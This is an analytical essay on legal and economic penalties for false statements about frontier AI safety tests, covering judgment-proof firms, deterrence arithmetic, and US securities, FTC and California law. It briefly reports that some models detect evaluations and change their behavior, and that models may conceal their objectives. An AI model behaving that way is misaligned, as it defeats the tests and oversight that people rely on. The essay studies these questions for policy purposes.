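# Penalties for misstating AI safety tests before any harm occurs

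## Why damages fail for catastrophes, and what punishing false statements changes

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release and tell the public, investors and governments what they found. Several bodies of law allow a regulator or a private party to act against a company for making false statements about these tests, even if the model has injured nobody. Most of these laws are American and older than the technology, but a few are recent and specific to frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models.

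Damages are the usual legal remedy for injury, but a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than everything it owns, and its managers know this in advance. This partly explains the interest in laws that penalize false test reports. Such a penalty can be imposed earlier and be much smaller.

### What developers test, and where they describe it

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous abilities, whether it behaves dangerously, or whether its safeguards hold. Developers usually describe these tests most fully in a system card, which they publish alongside a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, is more than 200 pages long. Anthropic tested whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It concluded that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic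 technical background synthesize a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic also measured how well the model could find and exploit software flaws, looked for jailbreaks (ways to get past a model's safeguards), and checked for signs of deception or evasion of oversight.

Describing a test result takes judgment. In one test, a variant of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals ran a simulated influence campaign, and its score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and appeared to have reached its ceiling. A reader who saw only the word "inconclusive" would learn much less than one who also saw the score and the reasons. It also matters which version a company tested, since Fable 5.1 has safeguards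 that Mythos 5.1 lacks.

Anthropic ran most of these evaluations itself and brought in outside testers for some. This is common practice, and it leaves outsiders little to check. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that frontier developers disclose so little about their testing procedures that self-reported safety claims are difficult or impossible for policymakers and researchers to verify.

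Such claims also appear in frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' published plans for assessing and managing catastrophic risk from their models. Frameworks mostly describe what a company will do, unlike system cards, which report what it has done. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for risk reports and external review. The company keeps a separate compliance framework for California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice.

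Companies make shorter and bolder versions of their safety claims in marketing. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model was "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than its predecessor, citing internal and external testing. In a post before the launch, OpenAI had promised to give more details of its safety testing in the system card. When Anthropic announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported a low level of misaligned behavior, such as deception, in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the two share an underlying model.

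Investors also hear about testing. In October 2026 Anthropic made public its S-1, the document an American company files before first selling stock to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company tells investors that it may delay, restrict or abandon a release if evaluations or monitoring show a need for more testing. Governments receive the reports that frontier AI laws require and the assurances that vendors give to agencies buying their systems. A company can describe one test to all of these audiences, and the audience largely determines which law applies.

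### How damages deter, and when a firm cannot pay

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets injured people sue whoever injured them, partly to compensate them and partly to prevent harm. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to keep adding precautions as long as another dollar of precaution saves more than a dollar of expected harm, and nobody has to tell it which precautions to take. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that because developers know their own systems far better than regulators do, the law should make them pay for the harm they cause and let them choose how to prevent it.

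Under negligence, the ordinary American rule, a victim must prove that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. Weil would instead apply strict liability, the rule for blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which makes the developer pay however careful it was. This would make developers liable for more harms but would not give them more money to pay with.

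A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court would award, so damages beyond the value of its assets do not deter it. Suppose a company has $10 billion in assets. A $10 billion accident would ruin it, and so would a $1 trillion accident. A precaution that reduced the larger accident to the size of the smaller would be worth nothing to shareholders, though it would save everyone else $990 billion. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that firms therefore take too little care and victims bear the losses that firms cannot cover.

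The argument also applies to small firms and to harms short of catastrophe. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) takes it from the legal economist Steven Shavell and applies it to young companies selling AI legal advice. The damages from an ordinary run of bad advice could exceed these companies' funds.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies of environmental liability which found that firms respond strongly to this incentive. Trout also notes the economist T. Randolph Beard's 1990 argument that a firm close to insolvency may pay for precautions with money its victims would otherwise collect. Precautions then cost the firm less, so in theory it could take too many. Shavell answers that this matters less as the accident becomes less likely, so the effect gives little reassurance about rare catastrophes.

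Whether the leading AI developers are judgment-proof therefore depends on the size of the accident. Trout considered a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, that start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to if their investors continued to support them. Those figures are already out of date. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic now has $131 billion on hand.

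Friedman cites two disasters for comparison. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, which Anthropic's cash would just about cover. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than 120 times the company's cash. Anthropic could presumably raise more money after a disaster if investors still wanted to own it. But Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and in a bankruptcy those suppliers might compete with the victims for whatever was left.

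Insurance can let a firm cover more damages than it could alone. It also makes the firm start paying for the risk of a distant accident now, since an insurer that monitors its customers closely will charge careless ones more every year. But a firm gains little by insuring against debts it would never have to pay. For that reason Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that the law should require firms to insure against catastrophes. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warns its investors that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

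### When nobody can sue

More money does not help if the catastrophe removes the plaintiffs or the courts. Weil observes that nobody can sue over human extinction, and that a disaster well short of it could stop the legal system from functioning. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) gives bankruptcy and the collapse of the courts as separate reasons victims could not enforce an award. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, describes an "extreme judgment-proof problem", in which there may be hardly anyone left to hold accountable.

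To make damages work better for catastrophes, Weil and LawAI favor punitive damages for near misses. When a system does modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more, the court would also charge the developer for the larger risk. This approach depends on near misses happening often before a catastrophe. Weil calculates that if a thousand occur for every catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to a thousand times the largest insurable loss. If only ten occur, the limit is ten times that loss, and Weil doubts that developers would then take the most extreme risks seriously.

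Friedman would make the other frontier firms pay whatever the responsible firm cannot. That would provide more money for compensation, but victims would still need a working court to get it. Under Trout's 2024 proposal, the government would charge developers a fee before any accident, in proportion to the risk they create. It would estimate that risk by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. Setting the fee would also require putting a price on a catastrophe that has never happened.

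### Paying for a crash and paying for a forged certificate

If a truck crashes because its brakes fail, the trucking company pays for the damage. If the company forges a brake inspection certificate, it pays a fine even if the brakes work and the truck never crashes. The payment for the damage is a harm-based sanction, which is due only once harm has occurred. The fine is an act-based sanction, which penalizes the conduct itself, whether or not harm follows.

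The difference is large for catastrophes. An official can impose the fine while the company is solvent and the courts are open. The legislature can also set the fine at a level trucking companies can pay, rather than basing it on the worst crash imaginable. A firm's assets still limit what it can pay under an act-based sanction, since a large enough fine would bankrupt it too. But that limit matters less if a fine much smaller than the cost of a catastrophe is enough to discourage forgery. The next section works out when that is so.

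The proposal applies the same idea to AI testing. A misstatement is a false or misleading claim, including a half-truth, about whether a developer carried out a safety evaluation, how it did so, or what the result was. For example, a company may mislead readers by advertising "external testing" when the outside testers saw only an early version of the model, even if every word is true. The proposal holds the developer responsible when someone discovers the misstatement, even if the model has not caused a disaster.

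Some other act-based sanctions go much further. A regulator can prescribe safety measures and fine a company for omitting them. Anthropic objected to this kind of "pre-harm enforcement" in a letter about a California bill, SB 1047. Weil quotes the letter and broadly sympathizes. Weil thinks nobody yet knows how to write rules that would make frontier AI safe, short of a ban beyond some level of capability. Friedman adds that the technology moves faster than regulators can. A penalty for misstatements is less exposed to both objections, because the official has to establish what the company did and compare it with what the company said, without needing to know what would make a model safe. Making that comparison may still be hard, but it is a more familiar kind of inquiry.

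Five legal routes lead to such a penalty in the United States:

- Securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about matters important to an investment.
- Federal consumer protection law empowers the Federal Trade Commission to stop deceptive claims to customers.
- State consumer protection laws give similar powers to state attorneys general and, in some states, to private plaintiffs.
- The federal False Claims Act penalizes vendors that knowingly deceive the government in order to get paid.
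- Frontier AI statutes, the newest of the five, regulate what developers of the most capable models disclose about catastrophic risk.

Some private plaintiffs must show that they lost money. None of the five routes requires that the model has physically hurt anyone.

### Deterring lies and making systems safer

Whether the penalty deters lying depends on what a developer gains from a misstatement, how likely it is that anyone will find out, and what happens if they do. The gain may be large. Trout thinks that the race for market share and other pressures distort the largest developers' decisions more than judgment-proofness does. In a race, a reassuring test report can bring a release forward by weeks or win a nervous customer. Discovery may be unlikely while developers run most of the tests and keep the records.

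More truthful reports could also make AI systems safer, because people act on them. If a report is worrying, customers can choose another model and regulators can look harder at the one described. Weil expects insurers to use safety evaluations to decide which systems to cover and at what premium, so false reports would undermine the insurance schemes that scholars propose as a remedy for judgment-proofness. Penalties for false reports may also lead developers to run tests that they would otherwise have only claimed to run.

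But a developer can honestly report the results of a poor test. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behavior accordingly. A developer could then report a reassuring result in good faith and be wrong about the model. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 that its ability to measure how aligned its models are may decline as the models get better at concealing their objectives.

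An honest report can also describe a risk that the developer has decided to accept. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, and it released the model. If that account is accurate, a law against misstatements provides no grounds to object to the release.

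## The economics of punishing the statement instead of the harm

Economists explain deterrence by assuming that people break rules for expected gain. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. In this view, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not necessarily in their motives. Becker meant the theory to cover tax evasion and other white-collar crime as well as robbery and murder, and it applies readily to a company deciding what to say about a safety evaluation.

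A government can discourage an offense by raising the punishment or the chance of conviction. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) traces the economic analysis of punishment to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and credits Becker with adding the chance of detection as a policy choice. Catching more offenders takes more investigators and courts, while a large fine costs little more to impose than a small one. A 10% chance of a $10 million fine costs the offender as much, on average, as a 20% chance of a $5 million fine, but enforcing it takes fewer investigators. However, Becker reports a common belief among people with judicial experience that the chance of conviction affects behavior more than the severity of the punishment does.

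The saving also ends once the fine equals the offender's entire wealth. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, a person commits a harmful act when the gain exceeds the fine, and the fine cannot exceed the person's wealth. If the harm is larger than that wealth, some people will commit acts that do more harm than good, which is known as the judgment-proof problem.

### What a precaution is worth to a firm that cannot pay

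*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models accidents in which a firm can pay damages only up to the value of its assets. The firm chooses how much to spend on care, and more care makes an accident less likely. In the model, care rises with assets, and a firm with few enough assets spends nothing on care.

The ceiling also affects whether a firm takes up a dangerous activity at all. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because its own expected loss stays small. An AI developer deciding whether to release a model is in a similar position.

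Let L be the size of the harm and A the firm's assets. The threat of damages makes a precaution worth this much to the firm:

fall in the probability of an accident × min(L, A)

where min(L, A) means whichever of the two is smaller. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, the developer has $100 billion, and a precaution would cut the probability of the catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society, which is 0.5% of $2 trillion. It is worth only $0.5 billion to the developer, which is 0.5% of $100 billion. If the precaution costs $3 billion, the developer will skip it.

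The formula describes strict liability, under which taking care only makes liability less likely. A negligence rule gives a stronger incentive because a firm that takes the care the law requires escapes liability altogether. Shavell shows that a negligence rule can therefore lead even some firms that could not pay for the whole harm to take proper care. If the law required this precaution, the developer would spend up to $1 billion on it to avoid a 1% chance of losing $100 billion. That is twice what it would spend under strict liability, but still only a tenth of what the precaution is worth.

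### Moving the penalty from the harm to the act

Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classifies enforcement methods by the type of sanction, the stage at which the law intervenes and who starts the action. At the earliest stage, the law prevents the act, as when a town fences its reservoir. The two later stages use act-based sanctions, which follow the act, and harm-based sanctions, which follow the harm.

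Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, uses an example to show that penalizing an act can deter people who have too few assets to be deterred by a penalty for harm. An act would bring someone a benefit of 50, but it has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm of 100 exceeds the benefit, so the law should discourage the act. A harm-based sanction works only if the person has at least 500 to lose, because a 10% chance of losing 500 costs 50 on average. If the state is certain to penalize the act itself, the person needs assets of only 50. Similarly, a fine slightly above $1,000 will persuade a firm to install $1,000 worth of fire extinguishers if it can pay the fine, however much damage a fire might do.

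Both examples assume that the state catches every offender. If it catches only some, an act-based sanction deters a firm only if the firm's assets are at least the gain divided by the chance of being caught. For a harm-based sanction, the divisor is the chance of harm. An act-based sanction can therefore deter firms with fewer assets only when the act is more likely to be detected than to cause harm. In the example with a benefit of 50, a detection rate of 10% would eliminate this advantage.

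Act-based sanctions have drawbacks that explain why the law does not use them for everything. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that regulation works better when injurers could not pay for the harm or are unlikely to be sued, and that liability works better when firms understand their own risks better than officials do. Liability is also usually cheaper to run, because most dangerous acts harm nobody and never reach a court. In the 2003 work, Shavell guesses that penalizing dangerous conduct in general would produce at least a thousand times as many cases as tort law does.

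Test reports from frontier AI developers are a much smaller caseload, since there are few such developers. The limits of what officials know are a more serious constraint. According to Shavell, safety regulators mostly regulate only what they can judge with confidence. For example, they require a hotel to have sprinklers, but they do not usually regulate how much wood it stores in the basement. Similarly, a regulator can judge whether a developer ran a test that it claims to have run, but would find it harder to judge whether one paragraph fairly summarizes months of testing.

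### The condition for deterring a misstatement

Suppose a developer would gain g from a misstatement. With probability q, someone discovers it and the developer pays a penalty F. The expected penalty is q times F, so lying does not pay when

qF ≥ g, with F no larger than A

The penalty needed to deter a misstatement does not depend on L, the size of the potential harm. A developer whose model could cause a $2 trillion catastrophe needs no larger penalty than one whose model could cause a $2 million accident, if both have the same gain from misstating their tests and the same chance of discovery. Since a firm cannot pay more than its assets, A, a fine can work only if the chance of discovery, q, is at least the gain, g, divided by A.

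The developer with $100 billion might gain $1 billion from a misstatement, perhaps by releasing a model earlier. If the chance of discovery and punishment is 20%, the penalty must be $5 billion to offset the gain, and the developer can pay that. If the penalty took everything the developer owned, a 1% chance would be enough.

Damages would not deter the same lie. Suppose the developer falsely reports taking the precaution that halves the probability of catastrophe. Skipping it raises the developer's chance of losing $100 billion by 0.5 percentage points, an expected cost of $0.5 billion, which is only half of what the developer gains.

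A small company that tests models for developers is harder to deter. Suppose it has $5 million, and a favorable but false report would win it a contract worth $0.5 million in profit. Damages would hardly deter it, because it can't pay more than $5 million however large the catastrophe, so reducing the probability of one by half a percentage point saves it an expected $25,000. An act-based penalty does better, but even if the penalty took the full $5 million, the chance of discovery would have to be at least 10%.

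| | Large developer | Small evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Assets (A) | $100 billion | $5 million |
| Gain from the misstatement (g) | $1 billion | $0.5 million |
| Penalty needed if q is 20% | $5 billion | $2.5 million |
| Lowest q that works if F equals A | 1% | 10% |

The evaluator gains 1/2,000 as much as the developer, but its gain is ten times larger as a share of its assets. Larger fines cannot make up for this difference, so officials would have to check the evaluator's reports more often or stop it from certifying models. Shavell recommends this kind of direct prevention for firms that could do great harm and own very little.

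### Why the size of the catastrophe drops out

The usual economic theory of fines bases the fine on the size of the harm. Polinsky and Shavell show that when the state catches every offender and offenders can pay, the best fine equals the harm. People then commit the act only when they gain more than others lose. For example, a factory pollutes and pays the fine if hauling away its waste would cost more than the pollution would cost its neighbors. If the state catches only some offenders, it must set the fine at the harm divided by the chance of catching them, so that the expected fine still equals the harm.

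Applying this rule to misstatements would bring back the judgment-proof problem. The developer that lies about the precaution adds $10 billion to the expected harm. With a 20% chance of discovery, the fine would be $50 billion, half of what the developer owns. With a 5% chance, it would be $200 billion, which the developer could not pay.

The $5 billion penalty is smaller because it only has to make the lie unprofitable, whereas the larger fine would make the developer pay for the risk. Aiming only to stop the lie makes sense if society has no interest in allowing profitable lies about safety. Polinsky and Shavell note that some scholars doubt whether gains from harmful acts should count as social benefits, and that leaving them out would justify more deterrence, perhaps complete deterrence.

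Customers may benefit from getting a useful model sooner, but the developer can release it early with an accurate report if customers and regulators will accept one. The misstatement makes a difference only when they would not accept an accurate report. This makes a flat prohibition on lying easier to defend than one on pollution, which often comes with a useful product.

However, the smaller penalty gives the developer no reason to take the $3 billion precaution if the developer is willing to report truthfully that it has not.

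### Remedies that aim at the risk itself

The punitive damages proposed in Weil (2024), *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, are meant to close the gap between $0.5 billion and $10 billion. In Weil's hypothetical example, an AI system runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. One hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each of the 100 would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

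That award is 200 times the harm each participant suffered. Weil acknowledges that courts resist such high multiples and that existing doctrine requires malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove in AI cases. State courts or legislatures could change these rules.

A developer might respond by suppressing small accidents while leaving the large risk alone. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, offers a formula meant to prevent this. A plaintiff's punitive award would be

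N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total ordinary harm the developer should have expected. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure across all the ordinary harms. For example, if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury reduce the catastrophic risk by 10%, EP is 0.2. Injuries closely connected to the catastrophic risk therefore lead to larger awards.

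The firm's assets limit these awards too. For the developer with a 1% chance of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe, N is $20 billion. For the developer's expected payment to reach that amount, a court would have to award $20 billion divided by the chance that a near miss occurs and leads to a successful lawsuit. The developer can pay at most $100 billion, so that chance must be at least 20%, which is twenty times the chance of the catastrophe.

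Weil suggests using model evaluations to estimate N. Some would test whether a system could cause a particular catastrophe, and others whether it would do so if it could. A jury that relied on a developer's false test reports would set N too low. Trout doubts that juries could estimate the risk consistently in any case, and suspects that developers would see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies to this kind of objection that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least has evidence from an actual failure. Penalties for misstatements partly avoid this problem, because an official can set one by estimating the developer's gain from the misstatement and the chance of discovery. The official needs to know the size of the risk only to decide how much effort to put into the whole program.

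Under Friedman's plan for shared residual liability, the other frontier firms would cover the shortfall. Each firm's share would depend on how risky it is, judged by measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Suppose the other firms have $900 billion between them. The precaution would then be worth $5 billion to the industry (0.5% of $1 trillion), but the developer that has to pay for it would still gain only $0.5 billion. Its competitors would gain the other $4.5 billion, so they would have a reason to demand audits or negotiate safety agreements with the developer.

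Friedman is counting on that pressure, and would allow an antitrust exemption for the agreements if necessary. But competitors would need reliable information about one another's tests to know where to apply it. The scheme also depends on a court first holding the responsible firm liable. If courts rarely do so, the other firms have little to fear.

Under Trout's plan for government insurance, the developer in the example would pay a perfectly priced advance fee of $20 billion without the precaution and $10 billion with it. The $10 billion saving equals the precaution's value to society, so the developer would buy the precaution for $3 billion without waiting for an accident or a lawsuit.

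The fee is hard to set correctly. The United States charged nuclear plants for a similar indemnity according to their maximum power output, and Trout observes that this cannot have encouraged operators to be careful about anything else. To get honest estimates from the experts in the survey, Trout would pay more for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, a respondent who expects enough of the others to be honest earns the most by being honest too. A developer would still want to understate the risk to lower its fee, so Trout suggests very large payments for good answers, or leaving out a developer's own answers when calculating what it owes. If the survey still put the risk at a tenth of its true level, the precaution would save the developer only $1 billion in fees, so the developer would not buy it.

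The government would insure the developers, but Trout concedes that it could not pay for an existential catastrophe either. The fee could still discourage developers from taking such risks, because the government would collect it before any harm occurred.

Penalties for misstatements can operate alongside any of these schemes. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone, because firms' limited assets weaken liability and officials' limited knowledge weakens regulation. Truthful test reports would add to officials' knowledge and would also help insurers. In Shavell's 1986 model, firms with compulsory full insurance take the right amount of care if insurers can observe it, and no care if insurers cannot.

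### Which assumptions carry the result

Some assumptions behind qF ≥ g affect only how large the penalty must be. For example, the developer gains at once but may not pay the penalty for years. If it discounts future costs at 10% a year and pays five years later, the $5 billion penalty must rise to about $8 billion. Officials may also penalize honest developers by mistake. If an honest developer faces a 5% chance of being penalized and a dishonest one a 20% chance, lying adds only 15 percentage points to the risk, so the penalty must be about $6.7 billion.

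Polinsky and Shavell assume for simplicity that an offender cannot use the gain to pay the fine. A company often can, which slightly increases the most it can lose, so the minimum workable chance of discovery for the small evaluator falls from 10% to about 9%.

The problem is larger when a developer tells several lies. If q is 20%, ten misstatements worth $1 billion each require ten penalties of $5 billion, and the developer could pay them all. If q is 2%, each penalty must be $50 billion and the developer could pay only two, so the judgment-proof problem returns for every lie after the second.

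The condition also treats the company as a single decision-maker, but an executive may receive a bonus for an early release and leave before the company pays the fine. Shavell observes that the threat of prison can influence people who would not be careful if only their assets were at stake, though prison costs society more than a fine does.

The result depends much more heavily on the gain being small compared with the firm's assets. If g is larger than A, no fine can deter the lie, even if discovery is certain. A start-up that will run out of money unless it releases its model this month has almost nothing to lose from a fine, and a false report may save it. A developer with far more money could reason the same way if it expects the winner of a race to take most of the market. The condition no longer depends on L, but it still depends on A, and a statute that caps the penalty well below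 A makes the condition even harder to meet.

Officials must also be able to discover the lie without a catastrophe. One reason Shavell gives for leaving safety inspections to public officials is that ordinary people cannot see inside a nuclear plant or a restaurant kitchen. They cannot see a developer's test records either. If officials examined those records only after a disaster, they would find the lie when the company could no longer pay the penalty. Even if the disaster were small enough to leave the company solvent, the penalty needed to deter lying could exceed the company's assets if such disasters were rare. With a 0.5% chance of such a disaster and no other way to discover the lie, deterring a lie that gains the developer $1 billion would take a $200 billion penalty, twice what the developer owns.

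## When a description of a safety test is legally false

An official who obtains a developer's test records still has to prove that the developer described the tests illegally. This usually requires proof that the developer made a statement, that it was false or misleading, and that it was material, meaning likely to matter to its audience. Some laws also require proof of what the developer knew. The harder these things are to prove, the lower the chance of punishment, q.

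### What counts as a statement

A developer can make a claim without stating it directly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) judges an advertisement by its overall impression on a reasonable member of the audience. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) gives the example of a Listerine label that put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a mention of colds and sore throats. The agency found that this placement implied that killing germs would cure a cold, although the label never stated it. Similarly, a developer that prints a high score on a chemistry test beside a sentence about biological weapons may imply that the test covered biology.

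If reasonable readers could understand an advertisement in two ways and one of them is false, the advertiser is liable for the false one. It is not liable for outlandish readings, such as a customer's belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

The FTC judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. A system card for AI researchers can therefore use technical terms that might mislead readers of a marketing page. But a caveat in the system card may not correct a misleading claim on the marketing page. Litton, which made microwave ovens, advertised a survey of independent service technicians and disclosed in fine print that it had surveyed only Litton-authorized agencies. The FTC found that the fine print did not correct the headline.

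The law ignores puffery, which is praise too vague to prove true or false. The FTC generally leaves alone exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, and courts usually dismiss investors' complaints about vague corporate optimism. But context can turn puffery into a factual claim. When a company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC rejected its puffery defense because the phrase reinforced the advertisement's other exaggerations about how well the antenna worked.

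### Opinions and what they imply

Much of a system card consists of judgments, such as whether a model could help a novice build a weapon. In the leading case on opinions, the pharmacy services company Omnicare told investors in a registration statement (Anthropic's S-1 is one) that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and investors sued. Willamette Law Online's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers Dist. Council Constr. Industry Pension Fund* (2015) explains that the Supreme Court decided such a statement of belief is not untrue merely because it turns out to be wrong.

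A statement of opinion can be illegal. Cleary Gottlieb's *In Omnicare, Supreme Court Clarifies the Scope of Liability* explains that investors can sue if the company did not hold the opinion or supported it with untrue facts. They can also sue if the company omitted facts about the opinion's basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the omitted facts can concern what the company knew or how it investigated the matter. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

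Suppose a developer tells investors, "We believe our model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon." This would be a misstatement if the developer's executives had privately concluded the opposite, or if the developer added "because twenty biologists tried and failed" when only five had tried. It would probably be misleading if the belief rested on a dozen questions that an engineer typed in one afternoon. However, the Court did not require companies to disclose every fact against their opinion, since investors know that an opinion may involve weighing conflicting evidence. So one dissenting evaluator would not normally make the statement misleading.

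The FTC has similar rules for opinions in advertising, but it generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, because consumers rely on experts. A frontier developer is presumably an expert on its own model, so the words "we believe" may protect it less in an advertisement than in a stock offering.

### Half-truths and silence

A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because it omits an important qualification. Rule 10b-5, the main federal ban on securities fraud, covers half-truths as well as lies. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the rule also covers silence.

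Macquarie owned a business that stored a fuel oil containing close to 3% sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule capping the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5%, and Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, and its stock fell 41%. An investor sued, arguing that another regulation had required Macquarie to disclose the problem. The Court held unanimously that failing to make a required disclosure was not enough for a private suit under the part of Rule 10b-5 at issue. The investor had to identify something Macquarie had said and show that the missing facts made it misleading.

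Under this rule, a developer that publishes nothing about its biological weapons tests has not told investors a half-truth about them. But it probably has if it announces "our model passed its safety tests" and leaves out that the model failed a biological weapons test.

Other laws cover more omissions. The Court noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can still prosecute companies that break its disclosure rules. Section 11 of the Securities Act also makes a company liable for leaving required facts out of a registration statement. In the FTC's view, offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose, so a seller that hides a serious defect can deceive customers without making an explicit claim.

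California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before or when they deploy a new frontier model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The summaries must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and certain other information, but they must generally describe what kind of information they removed and why.

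### When tests must exist before the claim

The FTC's policy statement on substantiation (the evidence behind a factual claim) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for every objective claim before they publish it. An advertiser without that basis has broken the law even if the claim turns out to be true, so the FTC does not always have to show that a claim is false.

If an advertisement refers to a particular level of evidence, the advertiser must have at least that much. The FTC's *Dietary Supplements*, an older guide for advertisers, uses the example of a mineral supplement whose seller says "university studies prove" that it improves athletic performance. The seller must have university studies that document that benefit. By the same reasoning, a developer that advertises "outside experts proved our safeguards work" needs tests by outside experts that support the claim, and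 even good tests by its own staff would not be enough.

When an advertisement does not mention evidence, the FTC decides how much is reasonable by considering the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false and the benefits if it is true. It also considers what the evidence would cost and how much experts think is needed. Because a false claim about catastrophic risks could have severe consequences, the FTC has reason to demand strong evidence for such claims. Expert opinion may help less, since researchers have not settled how much testing is enough to rule out a dangerous ability.

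A developer that announces a safety test result before running the test breaks the law, even if the test later produces that result. The FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case, whether the earlier evidence was adequate, or how broad an order to impose, so a favorable test might persuade it to drop the matter.

### Which falsehoods are material

Under the Supreme Court's test, a fact is material to investors if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. If a developer says it asked a model 1,000 test questions when it asked 990, the error is probably immaterial. If it conceals that its next model failed a test required for release, it is hiding something investors would want to know, because revenue may arrive later than they expect.

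The FTC considers a claim material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct. It presumes that express claims and claims significantly involving safety are material, although the advertiser can offer evidence against either presumption. Because the FTC also treats materiality and injury as the same thing, consumer law can penalize a false safety claim before any accident. In the FTC's view, the deception has injured a customer who would otherwise have chosen another product, even if the product works perfectly.

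SB 53 forbids "materially" false or misleading statements but doesn't define "materially". A court might ask whether the statement would matter to the officials and members of the public for whom the legislature required the reports. The statute also covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as help with weapons or escape from the developer's control. A false report about whether a model gives biased hiring advice would fall outside the statute, even if it mattered to employers.

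### What the developer must have known

The Texas Lawbook describes a claim under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the rule at issue in *Macquarie*, as a "scienter-based" fraud claim. Scienter means an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness about the truth. Scienter can be hard to prove against a large company, where the person who writes an announcement may never have seen the test logs. Courts disagree about when they can combine what different employees knew to show that the company had scienter.

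Other securities provisions require less proof of fault. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC need only prove negligence under two clauses of section 17(a) of the Securities Act. Section 11 is even stricter. According to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, the appeals court in *Omnicare* treated it as a strict liability statute, so the investors did not have to allege that the company knew of any wrongdoing.

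The FTC does not have to prove intent to show that a practice is deceptive. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a practice can be "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the business intended.

SB 53 exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so a sincere but careless statement is still illegal. An amendment added this exemption to the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

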